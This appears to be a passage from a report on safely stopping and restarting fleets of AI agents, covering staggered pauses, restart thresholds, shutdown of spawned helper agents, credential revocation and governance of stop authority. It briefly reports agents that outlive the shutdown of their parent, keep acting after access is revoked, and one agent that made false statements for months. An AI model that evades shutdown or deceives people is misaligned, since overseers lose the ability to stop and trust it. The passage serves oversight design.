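After suspending its service in December 2025, Waymo had its cars park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Depots can run short of capacity, as the drones' emergency landing sites did. If the depots together admit five cars a minute and every car has enough battery to wait two hours, 600 of 800 cars get in and the other 200 run out of power. The operator would have to start the recall earlier, find safe parking for at least 200 cars or open more depot entrances.

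Agents should enter the fallback state at different thresholds where possible. On the parts market, a tenth of the agents could pause at 650,000 euros of commitments, another tenth at 680,000, and so on up to 920,000. Each pause slows the spending, so the later ones may be unnecessary. The companies could rotate which agents pause first, so the same ones do not always lose business. Pauses should not be staggered when every further action does serious harm. For example, if a false price is causing all the agents to overspend, the market should stop them all at once.

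Each agent also needs a fallback that works without the network, the remote staff or the central computer. Testers can check this by disconnecting all three at once in simulation.

### Planning the restart

Restarting everything at once can bring back the original problem. Solar power systems that all reconnected at the same grid frequency could cause another surplus, much like the ten devices that shared one supply.

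The threshold for restarting a fleet should be well below the threshold for stopping it. If agents stop when the longest wait for a supervisor reaches 20 minutes and restart when it falls to 19, the fleet may stop and restart repeatedly.

A backlog of alerts also limits how quickly the fleet can return to full operation. Suppose the purchasing fleet's five supervisors share a queue of 144 alerts and can together clear 75 an hour. The full fleet raises 60 new alerts an hour, so if all 300 agents restart at once, the backlog takes 9.6 hours to clear. With half the agents running, it takes 3.2 hours, and with none running, it takes 1.9 hours.

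The market could readmit 30 agents every 15 minutes, which would restore the whole fleet in two and a quarter hours. The gap between groups has to be longer than the monitoring delay, or the next group will start before anyone can see what the previous one did. Before the first group returns, someone must confirm that the cause of the stop is gone and that the assumptions about the setting hold again. If the cause was an unapproved change, the fleet also needs a new certificate. Waymo restarted by area, resuming service the day after the power failure except where the power was still off.

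### Stopping software agents

The operator of a software fleet should first stop the creation of new agents, or the fleet may replace agents as fast as it loses them. If each of 300 agents has started two helpers, shutting down the original 300 leaves 600 agents running. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that is shutting down signals the agents it started to do the same. This fails if an agent crashes before it sends the signal, so the operator also needs a register of running agents and a time limit on each one.

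The next step is to revoke credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give agents access to tools and accounts. Reid and colleagues point out that in long tasks, a change of permission has to interrupt the agent. If the software checks permission only at the start, an agent could keep ordering for hours after its operator revokes its access. Each agent also needs its own credentials, because if 100 agents share an account, nobody can block a faulty one without blocking the other 99.

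Credentials that expire every ten minutes would stop even an agent that nobody can reach. But if the service that renews them fails, the whole fleet loses access within ten minutes, much as a single frequency threshold could have disconnected Germany's solar systems. The operator needs a backup renewal service, or a short grace period for tasks that are dangerous to abandon.

Undoing half-finished transactions is harder. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so the operator can return agents to their last good state. That restores an agent's memory and files, but it doesn't cancel orders the agent has already sent to suppliers. Suppose an agent has reserved 10,000 euros and ordered bearings but has not yet booked a lorry to collect them. Someone must cancel the order, and the market should release the money only after the supplier confirms. If it releases the money first and the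 supplier refuses to cancel, the fleet can commit the same 10,000 euros twice.

The operator should therefore withdraw an agent's permission to order before its permission to cancel. Supervisors also need a record of what each agent has done, so they can find unfinished transactions. Finishing a transaction is sometimes safer than undoing it. If the bearings are already waiting at the supplier's gate, a supervisor may do better to book the lorry than to cancel the order.

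Who can take these steps depends on the governance tier:

| Action | One organisation governs all | Several share rules, as on the parts market | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the creation of agents | The operator | The market refuses registration; companies stop new agents on their own systems | Each operator, for its own agents |
| Revoke credentials | The operator, for its own systems | The market, for access to the market; companies and outside services for the rest | Each service, for its own accounts; each operator, for its own agents |
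| Undo half-finished transactions | The operator, for work inside the organisation | The market, where its rules allow cancellation; buyers and suppliers for the rest | The parties to each transaction |

On the parts market, a manufacturer whose agents are behaving well has little reason to accept a stop that another company caused. The market's rules should therefore state in advance who may order a stop and which measurements justify it. Each company also needs someone on duty with the authority to stop its agents, and the market should make unannounced calls to test how quickly that person answers. If a company takes 53 minutes to answer, its 100 agents could commit up to 883,000 euros in that time by ordering at full speed.

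In an open environment, a service can exclude an agent only from its own platform. The organisers of the AI Village banned the agent that had invented the contact list after it had made false statements for months. Reid and colleagues call this a real remedy but note that it comes after the damage and has no effect beyond the platform. An operator on the open web can still program its own agents to stop placing orders when they lose contact with it, and to leave a record that lets someone else finish or cancel what they had started.
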